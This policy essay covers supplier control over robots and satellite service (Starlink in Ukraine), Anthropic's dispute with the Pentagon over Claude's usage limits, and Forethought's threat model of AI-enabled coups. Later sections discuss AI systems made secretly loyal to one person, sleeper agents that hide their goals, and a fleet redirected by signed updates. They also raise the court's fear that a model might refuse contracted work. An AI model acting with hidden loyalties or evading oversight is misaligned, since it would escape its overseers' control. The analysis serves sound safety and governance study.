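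Both sides agree that foreign humanoids are still rare in American factories. Semafor reports that people in the United States use them almost entirely for entertainment and research. The foundation sees this as the reason to act now, because keeping foreign robots out costs less than replacing millions of them later. Their rarity also means that the measure does little for security today, and that its value depends on whether American companies fill the gap.

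They may struggle to do so cheaply. Michael Perry, who leads commercial strategy at the humanoid start-up Persona AI, told Nikkei Asia that suppliers of actuators and batteries were already short of capacity before the new sourcing rules. Kevin O'Hanlon of the Global Electronics Association, a trade group, added that companies hesitate to invest because the next administration could undo the policy.

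Researchers have objected most strongly. Of 31 papers led by US universities that used humanoids or quadrupeds, 28 used Unitree robots, according to a review by the Association for Advancing Automation, another trade group. But the immediate effect on researchers should be small. The Foundation for American Innovation says a company or university can still buy older models and import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing and development. That limit is about three times the number of Chinese humanoids that North America seems to have received in 2025. The FCC has proposed cutting it to 40, which would still be enough for most laboratories but not for a start-up that wants to train its software on a large fleet.

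The security case for the bar is strong when a robot works in a sensitive place and its maker answers to a hostile government. It is weak for mowers and floor cleaners from allied countries, and the bar on those works mainly as industrial policy.

### The GUARD Act and Section 232

Two bills in Congress share the name GUARD Act, and news reports easily confuse them.

The Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act would require national security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and some other countries. Three House members from both parties introduced it on June 3 (The Washington Times, 2026). It was still in committee on July 22, when Robbins (2026), testifying for the drone and robotics trade group AUVSI, urged members to advance it. On July 28, the FCC achieved much of what the bill was meant to do and covered more kinds of robot.

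The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China. The House passed it on July 22 as section 163 of its annual defence bill, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026), but it becomes law only if the final version of that bill keeps it. It would close part of the gap that the FCC left for federal purchases, but it doesn't cover quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that armies have put rifles on.

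President Donald Trump has also used trade law against imported robots. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds a threat to national security. On October 28, 2026, Trump signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts pose such a threat. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the department found that the United States imports most types of robots and components, makes less than it uses and leaves some of its factory capacity idle. The department also found that equipment from certain foreign entities brings particular security risks because it handles sensitive data.

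The proclamation imposes no tariffs. It orders negotiations with trading partners and requires officials to report to the president within 180 days, by late April 2027. Tariffs could follow, and they could apply to the fixed factory robots and separate parts that the FCC's measure does not cover.

A tariff on parts would also make the domestic test harder to pass, because the Buy American rules count import duty as part of a component's cost. A 25 percent tariff would raise the price of the Texas company's Chinese actuators to $27,500 and cut its robot's American share from 56 to 50 percent.

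## Starlink in Ukraine: one supplier's power over drones

Market bans and export licences take effect when someone sells or ships a robot. A supplier can also control robots already in use if they depend on a service it runs. Many Ukrainian drones depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. A pilot steers such a drone remotely through an onboard terminal and loses control of it if SpaceX cuts the connection. SpaceX can do this while the drone is flying, whereas Boston Dynamics has to wait for a Spot's licence to run out.

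SpaceX supplied Ukraine's first Starlink terminals early in the war, and donors including Poland, Germany and the United States sent more. Ukraine had received over 50,000 by April 2025. Cook (2026) reports in *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* that Ukrainian forces mostly use the ordinary service for communications and data, not to guide strikes, and have no real alternative. Musk said in October 2026 that the Ukrainian front line would "collapse immediately" without Starlink.

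### Crimea, September 2022: coverage refused

In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. The drones lost their signal and washed ashore, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage around Crimea. Musk denied it, and within days Isaacson admitted that he had misunderstood (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk’s biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail*).

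The Washington Post, which had published the extract, corrected it. According to the correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast. When the Ukrainians discovered this, they asked him to turn it on, and he refused. Musk and his critics agree on the request and the refusal but differ slightly on what came before. Musk says Crimea never had coverage, while according to the correction he had disabled it. In Isaacson's final version, the Ukrainians also planned their attack without knowing about the limit.

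Musk first said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". According to The Kyiv Independent, he told a conference on September 12, 2023 that US sanctions covered Crimea, so SpaceX could not connect it without explicit government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to do so. The two reasons are compatible, but the first makes the refusal Musk's own moral decision, while the second leaves the decision to the president. Snopes (2023) interpreted his first statement as effectively admitting that he had chosen to prevent the attack. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that the fleet Musk had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

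### Kherson, about September 30, 2022: coverage reportedly cut

The other episode is more serious but less certain. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut existing coverage while Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson region. According to the version in Insurance Journal (2025), three people familiar with the order said that Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer, told colleagues "We have to do this", and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. The cut also reached parts of Donetsk province.

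Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a fuller version of the Reuters story, reports that surveillance drones at the front went dark and artillery units aiming by Starlink struggled to hit anything. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the blackout for the failure to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the shutdown seems only to have delayed the advance.

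SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say which part. Four months earlier, Musk had written about switching off Starlink in Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing". The evidence for the outage is good, because four people on the Ukrainian side described it independently of the three who knew of the order. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes only from those three unnamed people. Reuters could not establish his motive, the exact time or how long the outage lasted. The three sources believed he feared that Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons, a fear that some senior US officials shared.

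Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent such use. She did not describe those steps.

### Where, how fast and whose

SpaceX has three main ways to limit a terminal.

SpaceX can switch off Starlink service by area, which engineers call geofencing. The limit around Crimea worked this way, and Starlink still does not work over Russian territory. Geofencing is simple but works badly when the front moves. If the boundary follows the front line, soldiers who break through lose their connection.

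SpaceX can also stop a terminal that moves too fast. Since February 2026, ordinary Starlink terminals over Ukraine have worked only below 70 to 90 km/h, Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in Censor.NET's *Ukraine is physically unable to use commercial Starlink for strikes*. At 90 km/h, a drone would need more than two hours to reach a depot 200 kilometres behind the front and would be an easy target on the way. Speed is a crude guide to purpose, though, because the limit blocks an interceptor drone defending a city but not a ground robot hauling ammunition at walking pace.

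Of the three controls, only registration separates one side's terminals from the other's. SpaceX can refuse service to any terminal that isn't on an approved list, but the list shows only who registered each terminal. None of the three controls lets SpaceX determine whether a terminal is mounted on an ambulance or a bomb.

### Shutting out Russian drones

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. By 2024, however, Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that middlemen had imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At the end of 2025, the troops began putting terminals on drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. The number of drones with Starlink jumped in January 2026. A Ukrainian drone engineer quoted in *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) said nobody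 had previously seen Russian Molniya attack drones with Starlink, "but now they're everywhere". On January 27, drones reportedly fitted with Starlink hit a civilian train in the Kharkiv region.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the drones were dangerous because they flew low, resisted jamming and let a distant operator steer them in real time, The Insider reported. He called a "whitelist" of approved terminals the only technical solution. On February 2 the government approved a resolution requiring individuals and companies to register every terminal they use in Ukraine. Registering takes one visit to a public service centre, and SpaceX disconnects terminals that are not on the list. Even approved terminals work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to the ministry's instructions in Censor.NET's *Starlink registration*.

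SpaceX acted before the list existed. On February 1 Musk wrote that its first steps against Russian use appeared "to have worked". Fedorov said that no Russian drone using Starlink had killed a Ukrainian since then, according to aggregoctt's *Russian drones use Starlink, but Ukraine has plan to block their Internet*, a repost of a news article. That claim covered only a few days, and both men wanted the scheme to look successful. A Russian unit could presumably still pay someone in Ukraine to register a terminal, or use a captured one until its owners reported the loss. Either would be much harder than buying terminals in bulk through a third country.

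Ukraine's government decided who was entitled to the service and SpaceX enforced the decision, which was a sensible division of work. But the speed limit that grounded Russian drones also applied to Ukrainian ones, so for fast drones Ukraine had to rely on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which had no speed limit at the time.

### What the government contracts changed

The Crimea story led the Pentagon to reconsider its contracts. In September 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, raised the question of whether contracts should explicitly state that the military could use its purchases in war, Fortune (2023) reported.

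Starshield partly settles that question. It runs over the same satellites as Starlink, but SpaceX sells it only to governments. The US military orders it through a Space Force office under a contract dating from September 1, 2023, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026). Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. On paper, officials now make the decision that Musk made in 2022.

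That arrangement failed its first public test in October 2026. On the night of October 13, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones lost their connection. By October 15 they worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 km/h, and the cap stayed until October 24. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit the service came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Days earlier, American envoys had told Ukrainian officials they were frustrated that Kyiv kept striking Russian oil refineries.

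No one has admitted giving the order. A senior US official denied that President Donald Trump had made such a request, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no orders. The White House called it a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A malfunction seems unlikely, because the 160 km/h limit is about 100 miles per hour, a round number that looks like a setting. Zelensky said he did not know who was responsible, only that "technically, SpaceX turns these systems on and off". The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had told Musk to lift the limits. If so, the president had to ask the supplier to restore a service that the government supposedly controls.

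The dispute spread to the civilian service. Musk wrote on October 24 that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes" and that SpaceX had closed the loophole the week before, according to the Associated Press's *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026). Beskrestnov replied that the existing speed limit made such strikes physically impossible.

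Zelensky said civilians died because of the restrictions. In The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky pushes back against Musk, says Ukraine uses Starshield to defend itself*, he said Ukraine shot down 50 to 78 percent of Shahed-type attack drones when the latest wave of attacks began, and about 90 percent after service returned. He did not separate the speed cap's effect from other causes. But by his count, Russia launched nearly 2,300 strike drones in one week that month. At that rate, a fall in interceptions from 90 to 75 percent would let about 345 more drones through in a week.

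The contracts therefore gave the US government a say over Starshield, but SpaceX could still turn off the service. They also made it easier for the government and SpaceX to blame each other. They did add one new check, because Congress can question the Pentagon about its own contract. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an inquiry and planned to refer the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general.

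### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, had its own dispute with the Pentagon over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and refused to let a private vendor decide how it used a tool it had bought.

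After the talks collapsed, Trump ordered all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Days earlier, he had instead proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology.

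The Pentagon relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, and they disagreed about the outcome.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March and permanently on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to models it had installed on national security systems. Lin found that the company had no such access, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor.

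On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse work the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

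On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would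 probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much wider set of uses than the two at issue in the negotiations. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

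### Who should hold the veto

The four episodes differ in how much the user knew beforehand and whether it had anywhere else to go.

| Episode | What the user lost | Who decided | Warning to the user | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Coverage it had expected | Musk | None, by Isaacson's account | No real alternative |
| Kherson, 2022 | Coverage it was using | Musk, according to Reuters' sources | None | No real alternative |
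| Starshield, 2026 | Service at high speed | Disputed | None | No real alternative |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude for two uses | Anthropic | Stated during contract talks | Yes |

A supplier's right to refuse is easiest to defend in Anthropic's case. People who build a tool bear some responsibility for what they knowingly help others do with it, and they may understand better than the buyer where it fails. Anthropic named its limits in advance, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The appeals court's worry still has some merit. A commander can read a contract but cannot easily check how a model's training will make it behave, so limits stated in advance help only if the software refuses those uses and nothing else. If every leading AI company adopted the same limits, they would also together hold a private veto over lawful uses.

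The Crimea case is harder to judge. Musk had a serious reason to refuse, and no company has to support an attack because of an overnight request. But he had set a limit that the Ukrainians did not know about, and they planned an operation beyond it. The right to refuse does not cover withdrawing service that soldiers already rely on, as Reuters' sources described at Kherson. Ukraine went on to take the city without a nuclear response from Russia. That does not prove the fear was foolish, but it does show the harm that a private individual's guess about escalation can do.

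The opposing view is that elected governments should make decisions about war, because voters can remove a president but not Musk. Musk accepted a version of this when he said he would have obeyed a presidential directive on Crimea. But two elected governments had a claim to decide. Ukraine's wanted the attack, and the American government had jurisdiction over the supplier. A state may attach conditions to military equipment it provides to an ally, so Washington was probably entitled to limit Starshield. Yet voters can judge a decision only if they know who made it, and in October 2026 the president, the Pentagon and the company all denied making this one.

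In the Anthropic dispute, the same principle supports the Pentagon's refusal to accept a vendor's terms, which Lin did not question. It does not support punishing a vendor for criticising the government. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the government may walk away from the disputed deal but may not use its other powers to hurt the company. The appeals court's ruling extends what the government may refuse from that one deal to all defence work, and the former officials fear that AI companies will stop building safeguards if any one safeguard can get a company excluded from that work. The phrase "all lawful purposes" protects people only as far as the law does, and the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled.

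There is evidence that each side will misuse a veto it holds alone. During a public quarrel in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk then threatened to retire the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to examine whether it amounted to ending the contract. Lin found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic. If Reuters' sources are right about October, someone in the White House weakened an ally's air defences without admitting it.

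Splitting the veto between the supplier and the government helps less than one might expect. In the summer of 2026 Ukraine asked to use Starlink inside Russia, partly to hit missile launchers, and needed both Musk and Trump to agree. Zelensky said he had won Trump over, on the understanding that Musk had already approved, and then learned that Musk had not. The Financial Times reported on August 30 that Musk was open to the idea but considered it the White House's decision. Three people told the Kyiv Independent that he still opposed it (*Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*).

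Requiring two approvals prevents either party from starting a dangerous new use alone. At Kherson and in October 2026, however, the harm came from stopping a service that people were already using. Preventing that would require both the supplier and the government to agree before either cut anyone off. The rule would need an exception so that enemy users could be blocked quickly, as in February, when SpaceX began shutting out Russian drones within about a week of Ukraine's public warning.

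## What a developer could do with a large lead in robotics

SpaceX could ground Ukrainian drones because no other company could replace Starlink. A robot maker whose machines alone could do most physical work would have the same kind of power over far more than drones. How long it kept that power would depend on its lead, the time a rival would need to match its current capabilities.

The fullest case for worrying about a large lead in robotics is in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The report covers AI in general and discusses robots as soldiers and workers. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

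### The argument in five premises

Combined with Forethought's work on robots that build robots, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. One developer gets far ahead, most likely because its AI learns to do AI research and each new version speeds up work on the next.
2. It keeps its best systems to itself, so a few executives or officials have abilities that everyone else lacks.
3. Robots and AI replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a ruler now needs.
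4. The robots build more robots and factories, which turns a head start into a much larger fleet.
5. Outsiders find out too late, or no longer have any means of objecting.

If all five conditions hold, whoever commands the fleet could seize a government, or become so rich and necessary that a government could not refuse them.

The premise that robots could replace people matters most for a coup. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders in a way that robots loyal to one person would not. A plotter might not need many robots, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country when they could keep the rest of the army from stepping in.

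*AI-enabled coups* also warns of hidden loyalties. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workers to make the next AI system secretly loyal to him, and that system could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's machines. This is possible, since researchers have built "sleeper agents" in the laboratory, AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A robot maker might not need to hide anything in its machines beforehand, because if they accept any update it has signed, as Spot does, it can change what they do with an update.

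Exclusive access already has a precedent outside robotics. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a plotter would need fewer allies to cause targeted disruption. A developer far enough ahead in hacking could also take over robots that an army had bought from another company, without having to build any itself.

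Power could also concentrate gradually, without a dramatic seizure, as Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how, if AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, the government would lose its self-interested reason to look after everyone else. Elections would continue but matter less.

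### What a head start is worth when robots build robots

Suppose two developers start with the same number of robots, and each fleet doubles every *d* months by building copies of itself. One developer starts *L* months before the other. By the time the second starts, the first fleet has already doubled *L/d* times, so the leader has

2^(L/d)

times as many robots. After that both fleets double at the same pace and the ratio stays where it is, although the gap in the number of robots keeps growing.

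For a lead of 12 months, the result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time (*d*) | Doublings during the lead | Leader's fleet compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 times |

A leader with twice as many robots as its rival has a commercial advantage, while one with sixteen times as many could probably ignore the rival. Which row is realistic?

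Forethought's 2025 essay *The industrial explosion* estimates in two ways how long industrial capacity might take to double. The first uses data from American factories, which in 2022 added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and good AI management might cut this to one year or less. The second estimates how long a humanoid as able as a human worker would take to earn back its own cost, which after several corrections is also about a year. The essay's overall guess for the start of the process in the real world is looser, "on the order of a few years".

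Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar figure from better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy invested as much as it could in growth, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Binder concludes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, which matches the formula with *L* = 24 and *d* = 12.

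A three-month doubling time is much more speculative. It means sixteen times the output every year, far faster growth than even wartime economies have achieved. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected cases of industries that suddenly had to expand. The fastest, American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling every five months or a little more.

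Forethought expects the number of robots to double faster eventually, perhaps in days or weeks, because production gets more efficient with experience. The essay cites fruit flies as evidence that physical things can multiply that fast. But fruit flies eat food that already exists, while a robot factory needs steel, motors and chips that someone has to make.

### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only if both developers start at the same size, have the same constant doubling time and reinvest all their output in growth. It also assumes that the follower gets no help from what the leader has already worked out. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly.

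The biggest problem for an American developer is the size of the Chinese industry. Chinese makers ship about 97 percent of the world's humanoids, or roughly 32 for every one made elsewhere, a gap of five doublings. If shipments are a fair guide to factory capacity, a developer outside China would need a five-year lead to catch up if the doubling time *d* is 12 months, or a 15-month lead if it is 3 months. On these numbers, there is a serious possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance, a scenario Davidson and MacAskill discussed in a January 2026 conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

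Selling robots also slows growth. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. If the same held for a single developer, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 during its 12-month lead, rather than 2.

The formula understates the danger in one case, when growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this case with the equation Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. If a leader starts out twice as large as its rival, then by the time the leader has grown tenfold, the rival has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

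That result assumes that both sides are self-contained. If everyone else trades with one another, the leader competes with all of them together, and Forethought concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output to pull away. The United States has about a quarter, and according to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 percent. A company that started at 1 percent would have to double its output between six and seven times to reach half, even if the rest of the world's output did not grow. Forethought nonetheless calls it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could pull away, though less likely than a country doing so.

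Shortages are a more immediate obstacle:

- **Parts.** Denain and Rivière find that most robot components are plentiful, but precision reducers are not. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, which caps output at roughly 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry gets any. That is about five doublings above 2025 output. A fleet that doubled yearly would hit the limit in five years, and one that doubled every three months would hit it in 15 months.
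- **Sites.** A new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. A developer that broke ground in Texas with a 12-month lead would lose the lead before the plant opened. Converting a car plant is quicker, at six to ten months.
- **Energy.** By Binder's model, electricity generation would need about four years to double the first time, even in an all-out boom. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every one.
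- **Materials.** This is the weakest of the four limits. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so much dearer ore would hardly slow growth. Oil would run short, but only after the economy had grown severalfold.

A shortage of reducers helps the follower if both developers have equal access to them, because each eventually builds as many robots as the supply allows and the ratio between their fleets shrinks. But if the leader has bought the reducer factories, the shortage stops only its rival. Reducers can be made without clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand is heavy, so the leader would find it hard to control the supply for long.

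### The premises in 2026

No robotics developer is far ahead in anything outsiders can measure, including humanoid sales and robot foundation models. This is only partly reassuring, because the large-lead argument concerns what a company keeps private, and outsiders see only what companies sell or choose to show.

Governments can still act quickly once they know about a capability. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, within days of its release. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own use, there would have been no release to prompt those controls.

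Rivals can still copy advances quickly. Forethought thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance against computing effort, alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. It also doubts that anyone could stop a foreign rival from getting hold of a robot and taking it apart. The speed of copying is one of the best objections to Forethought's own worry, and Forethought says it is least sure about this part.

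Every developer also depends on others for parts, as American humanoid makers do on Chinese actuators and Chinese makers do on Nvidia's chips. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), the analyst Anton Leicht advises countries without leading AI companies to use this kind of dependence as leverage. Whatever AI cannot easily supply, such as chipmaking machines and production plants, gains value as intelligence becomes cheap, and its owners can bargain with it. But a patient developer could stop depending on them by selling products to pay for parts and using the parts to build its own supply chain.

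The premise that robots build robots is the furthest from reality. Most humanoids still do little productive work, let alone build other robots. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but people in ordinary factories build them. The six-month figure measures sales growth from almost nothing, not the *d* in the formula, so it is less alarming than it looks beside the table above.

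Humanoids may also not be the most important robots to track. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that they are not suited to advanced manufacturing, and Binder expects an automated industry to rely on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and manipulators on mobile bases. Production of robotic arms, which already help to make other robots, has been doubling only about every eight years.

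Binder thinks better AI would fix this, because a system able to do every remote job would have the spatial judgement and real-time control to run a machine, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for half a century. But Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics depends on more than intelligence, and that none of the well-known forecasts specify what engineers would have to solve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes the same complaint about predictions of physical technologies in general. The complaint is fair, but the speed with which Nvidia's GR00T 2 learns simple tasks suggests that the problem is getting easier.

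Economists raise a different objection. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the slowest task, or "weak link", limits total output. A factory with a thousand welding robots and one human inspector can turn out only as many machines as the inspector can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by Jones and Tonetti that automation brings explosive growth only if it removes every weak link, and suggests that human checking will be the last one removed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts this result with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

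Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This addresses growth but not power, because a developer that still needed people for some tasks would still need their consent. The need for checking would not hold back a developer that wanted power more than reliable products, because it could skip inspections and would then grow faster than its careful rivals.

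Several developments would show the premises coming true. Few of them would appear in the market statistics.

| What to watch for | Why it would matter | Who could see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work per robot fall steadily in a maker's own factory | Growth starts to depend on robots and not on hiring | The maker |
| A maker keeps most of its new robots while customers wait | It values a bigger fleet above sales | Hardly anyone; its shipments would fall, so it would seem to be losing ground |
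| A maker buys reducer or actuator plants, or most of their output | It escapes the main shortage and may impose it on rivals | Suppliers and competition authorities |
| Rivals still cannot match a robot's work a year after seeing it | Copying has stopped closing the gap | Anyone, if the maker shows the robot |
| An army buys robots that accept updates from one company or one official | A single person could redirect them | The army, if it asks |

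### Secrecy lengthens a lead and hides it

A developer with a dangerous lead seems to have a duty to guard it, because a thief who copied its model could do much of what the developer can. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that limiting access to a few trusted people does little good if a hacker can impersonate one of them or secretly alter the training code.

Security precautions also slow honest rivals. Suppose rivals would normally catch up in 6 months by studying the leader's products and papers and hiring its staff, but strict secrecy stretched this to 18 months. If fleets doubled every 6 months, the leader's fleet would be eight times the size of its rivals' instead of twice. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from noticing how far ahead the leader was.

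Secrecy might also get easier. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would drop sharply once a developer's research staff were AIs, since no employee could be bribed or change jobs. Such a company would avoid trouble like Tesla's with its former engineer, but it would also have no employee to give a warning like the one Figure's former head of product safety says he gave.

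Wide release shortens the lead and makes it visible to others, but it also puts the system in the hands of people who mean harm. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) makes the political case for accepting that risk. He argues that an institution controlling access to the frontier begins to see itself as governing a technology, not just building it, and that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. Musk's handling of Crimea fits this argument fairly well.

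Some people would prefer a single developer to lead. 80,000 Hours grants that a developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and that fewer people could misuse a dangerous technology if only one organisation had it. But it adds that competing to become that organisation could make everyone more reckless, and it does not settle which effect is larger.

Theft is a poor substitute for open release because it gives the developer's model to one rival, who will keep quiet about it, instead of to everyone at the same time. That rival could be a state with far more factories than the developer.

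A middle course is to keep the model secret but publish what it can do, so that legislators and rivals at least know a lead exists. The developer would lose some of its lead, because, as the o1 graph showed, a description of results can help others catch up. But that loss is tolerable if the aim is to stop one company from getting too far ahead, and a graph is much less useful to a terrorist than the model.

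### Three checks and their weak points

The proposed remedies are meant to prevent any small group from having sole use of a leading system. They were written for AI models and work differently on robots.

**Shared access.** 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. Hadshar wants more than one branch of government to have it. This would help legislators understand what a developer or a president was doing. But every additional holder is another target for thieves, and the developer could hand over a weaker version without the recipients noticing. A legislature that had the developer's software but none of its robots could also recognize a threat without having the means to stop it.

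A company could require several people to agree before anyone used its system for something sensitive, such as designing weapons or sending a new instruction to every robot in the field. This guards against a lone executive or a stolen password. It is much less useful if the chief executive appoints the other approvers, and a company with very few human employees may have no independent people to appoint. The company can also repeal the rule. *AI-enabled coups* acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects some to survive because no one person can switch them off, such as government oversight and terms of service enforced by software.

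The obvious way to give a robot fleet that kind of protection would be to split the signing keys, so that each update needed signatures from both the maker and an outside body. Like a shared veto over Starlink, this would need an exception for urgent cases, such as security fixes.

**Outside audit.** Auditors would test a system for hidden loyalties before an army or a government used it. This becomes harder as the developer's lead grows, because a developer with much better AI than its auditors could hide things they had no means of finding. An audit also covers only the version tested, so a robot's next update could invalidate the findings. Robotics companies are easier to audit than purely digital ones in one respect, which is that large-scale production is hard to hide. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory,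 which is around twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Inspectors who cannot determine a model's intentions can still count buildings, power connections and reducer deliveries.

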